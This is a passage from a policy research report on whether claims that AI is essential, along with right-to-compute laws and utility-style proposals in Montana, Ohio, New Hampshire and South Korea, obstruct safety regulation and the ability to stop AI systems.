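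Perez had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify every incident. They recorded what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements by rules set in advance and decided the hardest cases personally. A stop counted as available but not used if someone had the means and authority to stop the system but did not use them. If a stop was possible but did not exist, the study recorded whether technology or legal authority was missing.

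| Why nothing stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 972 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 | 52% |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 | 35% |
| Technology was missing | 126 | 13% |

Legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 incidents where a system could have been stopped but was not. Only 7 of the 40 AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez reviewed contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping it possible.

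The figure of 506 depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar harmful content. Perez attributed these incidents to missing legal authority because no law obliged anyone to stop such content effectively across borders, but technology cannot reliably screen it out either. Of the 506 incidents, 236 involved false or harmful information. If half of these were attributed to missing technology instead, missing authority would still lead by 388 to 244, but if all of them were, missing technology would lead by 362 to 270.

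The two AI models also agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was possible, and Perez has no measure of agreement for the finer choice between missing law and missing technology. The database is a biased sample because reporters are more likely to notice a harm that happened than one that somebody quietly prevented, so the true share of stopped systems may be higher.

The result was the opposite for agentic systems, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The technology to stop them was missing in 30 of 35 incidents, most of which involved vehicles or robots. A new law would not be enough unless someone also built a reliable way to stop these systems.

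Even so, the sample is evidence against the claim that dependence is the main obstacle in most cases. Few people would miss a program that makes fraudulent videos, yet such programs often keep running because nobody has clear authority to stop them. A legislature could grant that authority without taking anything away from ordinary users.

The study did not record dependence as a cause, so dependence might still explain some of these incidents. American courts used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, for years after critics documented its errors and racial bias. Perez classifies this as a lack of legal authority, but also describes the program as absorbed into the courts' procedures, which is a form of dependence. Widespread reliance on a system may also keep legislators from creating a power to stop it. Some of the 340 companies or officials who had a way to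 stop a system may have held back because they feared angering its users.

Researchers could test whether dependence matters by adding to each incident's record how many people used the system and what they could have used instead. If it does matter, people with the power to stop a system should use that power less often when its users have no good substitute.

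## Documentary evidence: how companies and governments argue that AI is essential

When executives and officials call AI essential, they are usually making one or more of four claims:

- AI is useful.
- Everyone should have it.
- A country cannot refuse it.
- Rules for it should therefore be light.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, though people often treat them as one. For example, clean water is useful, everyone should have it and no country could refuse it, yet governments limit what it may contain and punish companies that pollute it. Only the claim about light rules directly opposes safety regulation, and most of the best-known statements do not include it.

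### Lehane on access as a right

In an August 2025 opinion article, Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, argued that access to AI should be a right. He wrote that railroads, electricity and the internet brought great progress but also left deep inequalities. He compared AI to electricity and clean water, and said nobody should be locked out of modern life for lack of money.

Lehane asked governments to speed up planning for data centers and power plants, release more of their data, teach people to use AI, and buy it from newer firms as well as established suppliers. He also wanted users to be able to take their data when they switched services. Several of these policies would help OpenAI, which needs data centers and competes with older companies for government contracts. But he also wrote that AI systems should be "tested, evaluated, and held to account", and he did not ask for light safety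 rules.

Lehane's proposed right would entitle people to affordable services, whereas right-to-compute laws protect the use of computing resources from government restrictions. His right covers useful free tools but not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". A government could therefore withdraw one advanced model without violating it, as long as other good free tools remained. A freeze would be harder to reconcile with the right, because Lehane also wanted people to have AI that "keeps getting better". If legislators included continued improvement in the right, developers could argue that a freeze violated every user's rights, even though users would keep the tools they already had.

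OpenAI returned to the idea in an April 2026 policy paper, which proposed affordable access for schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. In a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI accepted that some systems "may need to be controlled for safety" and wrote that taking part in the economy should not require the most powerful models.

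### Altman on a metered utility

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AI to utilities on March 11, 2026, at a conference held by the investment company BlackRock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He said he expected people to buy intelligence "from us on a meter", like electricity or water, according to the transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. A few minutes earlier, he had said he wanted intelligence to be "too cheap to meter".

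He assumed that demand for AI would keep growing faster than the supply of computing power. If OpenAI could not build enough, he argued, either prices would rise until mainly rich people could afford AI, or society would have to ration it, which he thought almost always goes badly. He concluded that it was best to "flood the market". He was making the case for building data centers to people who finance them.

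Altman was describing how OpenAI would sell its product. He did not ask for the legal status of a utility, and he did not offer to let a public body set OpenAI's prices or to accept a duty to serve everyone. In 1898, by contrast, Samuel Insull proposed public control of electricity prices in return for exclusive territories.

Altman said AI would change society so much that the public, not the few companies developing it, should set the rules and limits through the democratic process, which he hoped would move faster. He did not ask for light rules. He used the importance of AI as a reason for public control, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

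He also said that governments need to be able to depend on companies like OpenAI. Less than two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, so the remark may also have been a sales pitch.

### Altman on a country without electricity

On September 2, 2026, Altman told G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that refusing AI would be "approximately as bad of an idea" as refusing electricity a century ago, according to Grabien's *A Country Rejecting Artificial Intelligence Would Be Similar to Rejecting Electricity*. He reasoned that every person, every business and "the entire machine of society" would need AI. He admitted that he was biased and promoting his own business.

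OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted government ministers to adopt AI and called its use "non-negotiable". Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders* reports that he also wanted enough constraints on OpenAI's systems "to avoid catastrophic risks". He warned of serious cybersecurity trouble unless people acted urgently, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'*. He also noted that society had taken a while to make electricity safe.

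Altman's comparison works as an argument against a country rejecting AI entirely, but safety proposals rarely go that far. New York switched off dangerous electric lights in 1889 without giving up electricity. A minister could fully accept the comparison and still require safety tests, support a freeze or withdraw one model.

At a conference on bank regulation in July 2025, Altman said that some schools had banned ChatGPT within a week of its release. By the middle of January, he said, school leaders were calling the bans a huge mistake because their students would not be globally competitive (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). If his account is right, fear of falling behind can lead to the reversal of a local ban even when hardly anyone has had time to become dependent on AI.

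### Who argues for light rules

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI predicts that access to advanced AI will become "a foundational utility" on a par with electricity, clean water or food. It also recommends that AI at roughly its 2025 level "should diffuse everywhere", and so should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". OpenAI argues for these light rules because it sees benefits in wide use and believes society could adapt to such systems, not because people could not manage without them. It recommends different treatment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and suggests that the whole field might have to slow down to study it.

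Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged officials at a G20 meeting not to regulate "hypothetical, theoretical harm" and said companies should take it upon themselves to develop AI safely. He told them that the worst outcome for a country was to be left behind. Many ministers nodded, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

The US government, which hosted the G20 tech meeting, also wanted a hands-off approach. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) points out that this suited the largest AI companies, since federal requirements could slow new releases and hurt their profits. The companies therefore had a reason to want light rules whether or not anyone needed their products. The meeting's objectives (G20, 2026) call for widespread adoption but also for "sector-specific,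 risk-based approaches to deployment", which leaves room for strict rules where the risks are high.

OpenAI has also called AI a utility while supporting regulation. In about May 2026, it announced in its newsletter, *Intelligence as a Utility*, that it was turning intelligence into "a global utility". In the same issue, it endorsed a federal bill to protect children online and an Illinois bill that would require independent audits of large frontier developers. It quoted Lehane's warning against repeating the experience of social media, where stronger safeguards for teenagers came only after the platforms were "deeply embedded in young people's lives". Lehane expected people to come to rely on AI and used that as a reason to regulate early, an argument close to the Collingridge dilemma.

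In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models and, once a comprehensive federal framework existed, to override state laws on the same risks. Whether that would make the rules lighter depends on the federal framework. If Congress required evaluations but no independent audits, for example, a developer in Illinois could have fewer duties than the state bill would have imposed.

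The table compares these statements. All of them assume that AI is useful.

| Statement | Everyone should have it | A country cannot refuse it | Rules should be light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, August 2025 | Yes | Not argued | No; asks for testing |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Yes | Not argued | Yes for AI of that time, no for superintelligence |
| Altman, March 2026 | Yes | Warns against slow adoption | No; wants democratic rules |
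| OpenAI newsletter, about May 2026 | Yes | Not argued | No; endorses two bills |
| Altman, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No; accepts limits on catastrophic risk |
| Huang, September 2026 | Wants every country to adopt it | Yes | Yes, where he considers the harm hypothetical |

Critics doubt that OpenAI's support for rules is consistent. Tech Policy Press compares OpenAI's April 2026 paper with SB 1047, a California safety bill that the company had lobbied the governor to veto. Both call for audits, incident reporting and wider access to computing power. According to the article, OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state regulating AI systems. Other critics suspect a commercial motive for supporting rules, because large developers can afford compliance more easily than small rivals.

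The comparison with electricity can also be an argument against light regulation. Ridyard (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, replied to Altman that electricity comes with "a plethora of regulations and safety protocols". An electrician wiring a house must follow rules even though the family needs light. The history of electricity supports this objection, though many of the rules concerned prices rather than safety.

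### South Korea's free AI

South Korea has the most ambitious public program. *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (Bahk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, wrote on Facebook that "access to AI should now be regarded as a basic right". He reasoned that AI would increasingly determine people's chances in education and work, so the state had to make sure nobody was left out. The post created no legal right, but the government backed it with a program called "AI for Everyone".

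South Korea's program offers all 52 million residents a free chatbot with no usage limits, according to PYMNTS's *South Korea Turns AI Into a Public Utility* (2026). It also includes an AI agent that works out which benefits or scholarships a person qualifies for and completes the application. Bidding opened to companies on July 13, and the government planned a public test in late September and a national launch by the end of the year.

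Companies that win a place get public support, including access to AI chips. In return, they must keep the essential functions free even after the publicly funded computing power runs out, though they can charge for premium features. They must also send at least 50% of requests to their own Korean model and another 30% to models from other Korean companies. This requirement helps Korean developers and could reduce the risk of a foreign government cutting off the service, as the United States did to foreign users of Fable 5 a month earlier.

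Kim wanted the state to remove barriers and then "step back", but the claim that everyone needs AI led to new duties for its suppliers, similar to universal service for the telephone. The duties that Bahk and PYMNTS describe concern price and where the models come from, not safety.

The program could make the agent harder to withdraw later. Suppose a million people came to rely on it to apply for benefits, and officials then found that it leaked personal data. Switching it off would protect people's privacy but delay their payments, unless the welfare offices had kept enough staff to process applications by hand.

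### The case for guaranteed access

In the United States, Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues for guaranteed access on grounds of fairness. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, warns of a society in which justice and opportunity go to those with the largest AI budgets. (A token is a small piece of text, the unit in which developers usually measure and sell the use of a model.)

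Frazier imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer uses it to deny a claim, and a competitor uses it to cut costs. Maria has only a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. To show how useful better help could be, Frazier cites a study in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time.

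Frazier wants Congress to give every American a monthly allowance of tokens, which people could spend with any certified provider. The Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases. The money could come from a charge on large frontier developers or from the fund that now subsidizes telephone and broadband service. He rejects Altman's idea of giving every citizen a share of one OpenAI model, because it would leave a single company in control.

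Certification under his plan would give the government a chance to require safety tests. Since Maria could take her allowance elsewhere, she would lose less if officials withdrew her usual model. But millions of people with a monthly allowance could unite against a general shutdown, much as pensions created groups that defended them. If a charge on developers' revenue paid for the allowances, a freeze that reduced that revenue would also shrink the fund.

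Much of Maria's disadvantage comes from other people's use of AI, and she needs it partly because her landlord and insurer have it. A rule that took the same model away from all three would not widen the gap between her and them, so Frazier's argument counts more against unequal access than against restriction in general. It would count strongly against a rule that cut off free services but let large firms keep theirs.

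Arguments from disability and health depend less on what others have. *Make access to AI a human right* (2025), a column in the Manila Bulletin, describes AI as a way past barriers of language, literacy and disability, and calls for a right to AI that is both capable and safe. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper for the G20 ministers, suggests that AI agents could help people with disabilities and those caring for relatives to take on more work. A blind man who uses AI to read his mail may lose far more in a shutdown than the typical user, who in March 2026 would have accepted about $11 to give up AI for a month.

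OpenAI's Sam Altman told bank regulators in 2025 that in much of the developing world, the alternative to a ChatGPT doctor is "nothing at all". Where that is true, withdrawing a medical chatbot could do serious harm. But the lack of doctors is also a reason to test the chatbot, since patients have nobody else to catch its mistakes. Altman said in the same talk that he would not want to entrust his own health to ChatGPT without a human doctor involved.

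Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that AI runs on finite and unevenly distributed energy and computing power. A guaranteed right to unlimited use today could therefore conflict with the needs of people in the future.

*The Right to AI* (2025) defines the right to AI as a right of individuals and communities to "shape, critique, and govern" the AI systems that affect them. Such a right need not be a right to use AI. A town could invoke it to demand that its welfare office stop using a faulty system.

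### What the political advertisements leave out

Leading the Future is the largest political group campaigning for AI-friendly policy in the material on the 2026 elections. As a super PAC, it can raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates. Technology executives and investors back it, and by April 2026 it and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Some of the people behind OpenAI's public statements are also involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been the biggest donor and that Lehane is considered a force behind the effort.

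The group supports candidates who favor a "national regulatory framework for AI", which NOTUS describes as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Rival groups, including Public First, campaign for stronger safeguards, and Anthropic has given that side millions of dollars.

Their early advertisements mostly did not argue that AI is indispensable, or appeal to jobs and competition with China. Before the first primaries in Texas and North Carolina, NBC News found that ads from both sides did not mention AI and instead covered subjects such as immigration. Political Bytes (2026) reports that ads in Illinois praised Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that ads from American Mission, part of the Leading the Future network, did not mention AI either.

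The argument about China was more common in government. Gizmodo notes that the Trump administration had long defended light rules as necessary to win the AI race. Executives also defended data centers by pointing to jobs, mainly in construction.

If the group's strategists had thought that voters were afraid of losing their chatbots, they could have warned that a candidate would take them away, an appeal similar to the one Uber made to its riders. Their silence suggests that they saw little to gain from the subject, which would fit the polls showing that most Americans want AI to slow down. But this is weak evidence, because groups in other fields also run ads about whatever moves voters. The reports cover ads from the primaries, and general election ads may have differed.

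Leading the Future's success rate is also hard to interpret. Of the 28 candidates it had backed in primaries, 25 had won, one had lost and two were awaiting their elections, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But Public First Action, which wants stronger rules, had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one. Both groups probably picked many candidates who would have won anyway. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

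Money can influence legislators even if voters never think about AI. A member of Congress who fears $5 million in hostile ads about immigration has a reason to weaken an AI safety bill, whether or not people depend on chatbots.

### Warnings and proposed limits

Altman has described dependence on AI as a danger as well as a business opportunity. When asked at the July 2025 conference what kept him up at night, he named three fears: an enemy using superintelligence first, people losing control of an AI system, and models that "accidentally take over the world" by becoming so ingrained in society that people have to rely on them without understanding them.

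Altman gave two examples of this last fear. Some young people already felt unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, which he said "feels really bad". Later, a president might be unable to do better than follow the advice of a version of ChatGPT that nobody fully understood. Each decision to follow it might be right, he said, but society would have handed over much of its decision-making. This closely resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Altman proposed no rule against it and said OpenAI was still trying to understand what to do.

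Eight months later, at the BlackRock conference, he said it would be an "interesting threshold" when company heads and presidents could no longer do their jobs without heavy use of AI. He thought this was probably not far away, but added that a person would still have to exercise judgment and stand behind the decisions.

By June 2026, OpenAI was arguing both for universal access to AI and for the ability to slow its development. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, begin *Built for broad benefit* (2026) with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s and argue that everyone should have as much AI as they need. They then call for an international organization that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". The two aims are compatible, since people can keep using existing models while developers delay the next ones.

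OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 30, 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold.

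On the ladder of restrictions, this is a conditional freeze that developers would agree to among themselves. Pressure against it would come more from competition than from users, because a developer that stopped at a limit could lose customers and investors to one that kept going. A voluntary agreement also lacks the force of law, and the companies that sign it could change the limits later.

Shared rules may even help countries keep their access to frontier models. Semafor reports that, at a G7 meeting, an OpenAI official expressed hope that common standards would be a "pathway" to continued access. For countries that rely on American models, agreeing to standards could be better than risking another sudden order like the one against Fable 5.

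### Whether the arguments persuade anyone

These statements show what their speakers thought would persuade a particular audience. Altman talked to investors about unlimited demand, to ministers about the downsides of refusing AI, and to bank regulators about its dangers. He may have believed all of it, but his choice of emphasis is evidence of a strategy, but not of its success. Historians have the same difficulty telling whether the electric industry's publicity campaign of the 1920s worked.

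The public seems to have remained unconvinced. Hundreds of people protested outside while Altman and Huang spoke in Chapel Hill, according to *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In a poll that week, two-thirds of Americans opposed a data center in their area. Dozens of local governments in North Carolina had adopted moratoriums or tighter zoning rules, and Texas's Republican governor, in a close race for re-election, had also proposed stricter rules for data centers. These measures would not stop people from using chatbots, but they are the kind of restriction that arguments for AI's importance should have discouraged.

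Light regulation does not prove that arguments about AI being essential worked. Altman told Axios that when he first testified to Congress in 2023, he expected it to set up a basic framework for advanced AI. He said it had not done so because the technology moved quickly, legislators feared slowing innovation, and it is hard to get Congress "to do big things". He did not mention users' dependence on AI as a reason.

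To show that an argument had an effect, researchers would need to trace its influence on a particular decision. The link would be fairly clear if a committee removed a shutdown power from a bill after hospitals testified that they could not work without AI, and its members cited that testimony as their reason. The link would be much weaker if they removed the power after a meeting with donors and spoke only about China.

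## Legal evidence: access to AI as a right or a public utility

A law can protect access to AI in several ways, and each creates a different obstacle for a government that wants to test or suspend a model.

| Legal form | Who must do what | What stands in the way of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right to compute | The government must leave private computing alone unless it has a very strong reason | Officials must prove that the rule is necessary |
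| Public utility | The company must serve everyone on fair terms without interruption | The company's duty to keep serving |
| Civil right to AI | The government must make sure that people have access | People may be entitled to a substitute |

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first state law of its kind, requires any government restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software, networks and machine learning, so the act covers a home laptop as well as a data center.

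American courts use similar phrases to judge laws that restrict fundamental rights. A compelling government interest is a purpose important enough to justify limiting a right. The act defines it as an interest "of the highest order in protecting the public" that milder measures cannot achieve. A narrowly tailored rule restricts people no more than its purpose requires. If a data center's fans keep the neighbors awake, for example, a nighttime noise limit would probably pass the test, but a ban on all data centers would probably fail because the noise limit would solve the problem.

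The act gives four examples of compelling interests: risk policies for infrastructure that AI controls, action against fraud, protection from deepfakes, and action against nuisances from data centers. The list is open-ended, so a court could add the prevention of a catastrophe. But the government actions covered by the act include a "test" and a "permit", so a safety test before release could need the same strong justification as a ban.

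The act does not override federal law, so it would not have protected Montanans from the federal order that shut down Fable 5. It covers only lawful purposes, and the legislature decides much of what is lawful. It is an ordinary statute, so later legislatures can amend or repeal it. If they passed a conflicting safety law, a court would usually follow the newer and more specific law. In practice the act may restrain cities, counties and state agencies more than the legislature.

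The legislature tried to give the right a stronger, constitutional basis. According to Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025), the state constitution's protections of property and free expression already "embody the notion" of a right to use computing resources. A court that agreed could strike down later statutes too, but judges interpret the constitution for themselves. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied the act.

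A dispute over data centers could have led to such a ruling. In August 2026, a citizens' group in Butte, Montana, was seeking a local vote on whether new data centers should need voter approval. The lawsuit over the proposed vote concerned the deadline for signatures (Drew, 2026, *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit*). If voters adopted the measure, a data center company could invoke the act, and the county could reply that it was preventing a nuisance.

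Montana's act is weak evidence that dependence on AI blocks regulation. Its preamble mentions economic growth, national security and the risk that governments will infringe on property and speech, but not people's inability to manage without AI. The sponsor, State Senator Daniel Zolnikov, explained his aim in the Kiowa County Press article *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*: "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way". Montana's legislators introduced 48 AI-related bills that year, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

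Still, the act could matter more as dependence grows. In 2025 it took nothing from most voters, and few would have noticed a limit on local regulators. If the act survives until many Montanans rely on AI, those users and their suppliers will already have a legal defense against regulation.

### The shutdown duty that Montana dropped

The original version of the act would have made AI easier to switch off in critical infrastructure. As Zolnikov introduced it, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required organizations that let AI control such infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review it every year.

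Legislators removed these duties before the bill passed. The final act requires only that the operator develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after it starts using the system, taking account of a recognized set of guidelines. The operator does not have to test the policy, send it to a regulator or keep any manual controls.

Operators can, for example, use guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. A copy of its guidance at myctrl.tools includes a question about whether an organization has procedures for retiring an AI system. A careful power company might therefore plan for a shutdown, but the act only requires it to consider the guidance.

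Even this mild duty may apply to few systems. It covers "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the act never defines that term. Other AI laws use it for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it is unclear whether setting the pressure in a water main would count. The act also excludes cybersecurity tools, and chatbots that provide information under a policy against unlawful content.

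Some accounts of the act include requirements that were dropped from the final version. Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025) still describes the measure as "requiring shutdowns", and Lee and Castro write in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* that infrastructure operators must keep a way for people to take over in an emergency.

The change also makes it harder for regulators to require an off switch. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure among the compelling interests, and an agency that required an off switch could have cited that sentence. The final act lists only a risk management policy, so the agency would have to persuade a court that an off switch was necessary.

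### Similar bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, has adopted Montana's test. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* uses the same wording and leaves a blank for each state to insert the relevant parts of its constitution. But it omits Montana's requirement that infrastructure operators develop a risk policy. A state that copied the model would limit its regulators without imposing even Montana's mild safety duty on operators.

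Other proposals had made little progress by the latest available records.

| State | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment, CACR 6 | The House rejected it in January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | Right to compute bill, HB 1124 | It passed the House in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May |
| Ohio | Right to compute bill, HB 392 | A House committee approved it in June 2026; the full House had not voted by August |
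| Idaho | Limits on AI regulation, SB 1067 | It died in committee after its introduction in February 2025 |

New Hampshire's House passed its right-to-compute bill without a recorded vote, after a committee had backed it 15 to 0, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). But NH Cornerstone's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) counts 96 public comments against the bill and 11 in favor. People who comment on bills are a small, self-selected group, so these numbers don't measure public opinion. Still, users did not rally in large numbers to protect their access to AI, although the main hypothesis might have led legislators to expect that they would.

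The New Hampshire amendment would have protected the right more firmly, because legislators cannot override a state constitution with an ordinary law. The committee considering it voted 17 to 0 against it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025). Ohio's legislators would also remain free to limit the right. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would restrict state agencies and local governments but explicitly exempt the legislature.

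Ohio's bill is broader than Montana's in one respect, because it explicitly protects developing and deploying computing resources as well as owning and using them. It also lists the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure as a compelling interest. An Ohio agency could therefore use people's dependence on the power grid as a reason to restrict an AI system that endangered the grid.

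According to Lee and Castro, Idaho's failed bill would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing laws that disrupted the development, training or use of AI. A year later the state adopted a chatbot safety law. It takes effect in July 2027, and the state attorney general will enforce it (BillTrack50, 2026). Idaho's legislators evidently did not consider a hands-off approach to AI settled policy.

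### What a utility owes its customers

Utility law mainly creates duties for companies, where a right to compute creates duties for the government. The details vary by industry and state, but four duties are common:

- **Duty to serve:** the company must accept every customer in its area who pays and follows reasonable rules.
- **Fair prices:** a regulator makes sure that customers do not pay much more than the cost of service plus a reasonable profit.
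- **Non-discrimination:** the company must treat similar customers alike.
- **Continuity:** the company must keep the service running and may need permission to end it. An American telephone company, for example, generally needs the Federal Communications Commission's approval before it stops serving a community.

These duties leave room for safety rules. An electric company can disconnect a house with dangerous wiring, and an AI company with a duty to serve could close the account of someone who used its model to write malware. But the rules would have to be reasonable, and the customer could complain to the regulator. A company that cut people off after a single suspicious question might lose that dispute.

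A non-discrimination duty could cause more trouble. A startup could argue that Anthropic unfairly limited Claude Mythos 5 to selected organizations. Utility law permits different treatment of customers who differ in relevant ways, so Anthropic could reply that a vetted security team presents less danger than an unknown customer. It would then need defensible criteria and could not use safety as an excuse to keep the model from a competitor.

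The duty to charge fair prices could help pay for safety. Suppose a safety test costs $4 million a year and a company has 2 million customers. If the regulator allowed the company to pass on the whole cost, each customer would pay $2 more a year, and the company would have less reason to fight the test. Passing on the cost works best for a monopoly, because customers of a company with rivals could switch to avoid the higher price.

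### Which parts of the AI industry might become utilities

The AI industry has several layers. Chipmakers supply cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers of foundation models, and thousands of other firms build products on those models. A central question for Sitaraman is which of these layers need utility regulation and which regulatory tools suit each one. He points out that lawmakers never applied a single set of utility rules to every industry. Declaring "AI" a utility would therefore leave most decisions open.

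Sitaraman lists several reasons why competition may work badly in a utility industry. They apply unevenly to AI:

- **Few efficient suppliers.** Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it, while almost any programmer can build a simple app on top of one.
- **Network effects.** Unlike a telephone, a chatbot does not become much more useful when more people have one.
- **High switching costs.** A person can open a rival chatbot in a minute, but a bank may need months to replace a model inside its software.
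- **Connections between suppliers.** Telephone companies must connect their networks so that customers can call each other. Most chatbots work without being connected to their rivals.

By these criteria, the case is strongest for cloud computing and for the foundation models that other businesses build into their products. It is weaker for consumer chatbots, although most people have these in mind when they call AI a utility.

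Utility law offers three main tools for a concentrated layer, and they affect safety rules differently. Structural separation stops a company from owning businesses in two layers. A cloud company could not own a leading model developer, for example, so an order against the developer would not threaten the cloud service. Non-discrimination rules would make a foundation model available to rival app makers on equal terms, which could increase the number of products that depended on it. Interoperability rules would do the most to make a later suspension bearable, because they would require common formats that let a firm move its data and instructions to another supplier.

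Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, whose recent work connects utility rules to dependence on AI. Vanderbilt University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists a 2026 paper on "AI neutrality", about the many startups that rely on foundation models. Another paper, *After the AI Crash*, proposes reforms that Congress could adopt if the AI investment boom collapsed, such as utility-style regulation and turning abandoned data centers into a public cloud. Both papers treat reliance on AI as a reason to regulate its suppliers, though the dangers they address are mainly economic.

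Julie Cohen objects that utility law secures fair access more than it controls harm, and her objection still applies. A company could meet all four duties while offering a model that helped criminals attack hospitals.

Sitaraman's list of aims partly answers this objection, since it includes preventing poor service and sustaining democracy as well as securing access. A regulator could treat a dangerous model as poor service. But utility commissions were designed to study costs and customer complaints, and an attack on a hospital using a model harms people who may never have bought it. If legislators wanted a commission to prevent such attacks, they would have to assign it that task and give it staff who could test models.

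### A civil right to AI

A civil right to AI would oblige the government to ensure access for people who have no computer or cannot pay for a service.

Under Chen's test, access becomes a right once people cannot participate meaningfully in society without it. French and American judges reasoned similarly about the internet, but their rulings only limited the government's power to exclude people.

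The government's own choices partly determine whether exclusion from AI has this effect. If a pension office accepted applications only through an AI agent, people without the agent could not claim their pensions. The government could solve the problem by giving everyone the agent, or by keeping a counter where staff accepted paper forms. Both solutions would let people claim their pensions, but only the counter would still work if officials had to suspend the agent.

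Scarcity could limit such a right. According to Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?*, Crowcroft and colleagues model how demand for AI could outgrow the supply of energy, network capacity and computing power. They expect access to AI's output to shrink over time, even if models keep improving, unless the technical systems that deliver it change. A right that accounted for scarcity might justify some restrictions on use, such as limits on wasteful applications.

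As with Lehane's proposed right, the wording would determine which restrictions remained possible. A right to "the most capable AI available" would be an argument against both a freeze and the withdrawal of the leading model. Frazier would guarantee everyone an allowance rather than a particular model, and rejects the auction that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has proposed for distributing advanced AI.

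### One safety rule under different laws

Suppose a state requires developers to pay for an independent test before they release a powerful model. The test checks whether the model can help an unskilled person break into a water utility's control system. If it can, a state agency may suspend the model for users in the state until the developer fixes it. Federal law might override such a rule, but assume it does not.

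**Ordinary review.** An American court would usually treat the rule as a regulation of business and uphold it if legislators could reasonably have believed that it served a legitimate purpose, such as protecting the water supply. The developer would have the burden of proving otherwise. The state would not need to prove that an attack was likely, and the number of people who relied on the model would hardly matter. The agency would have to let the developer contest the suspension, but in an emergency it could suspend the model first and hold the hearing afterwards.

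The developer would probably argue that the model's answers are protected speech, a question American courts have not settled. If the court agreed, the state would have to justify the rule. Under intermediate scrutiny, it would have to show that the rule serves an important purpose and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court might apply a stricter standard because the test concerns what the model tells people.

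Montana faced a case of this kind after it banned TikTok within the state in 2023. The company and a group of users sued, and the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Opinion and Order* (2023) temporarily blocked the ban before it took effect. The digital rights group EFF explains that the judge did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because the ban failed even the less demanding test of intermediate scrutiny. Kiowa County Press reports that a court later dismissed the case after both sides agreed that TikTok's sale had made the ban void.

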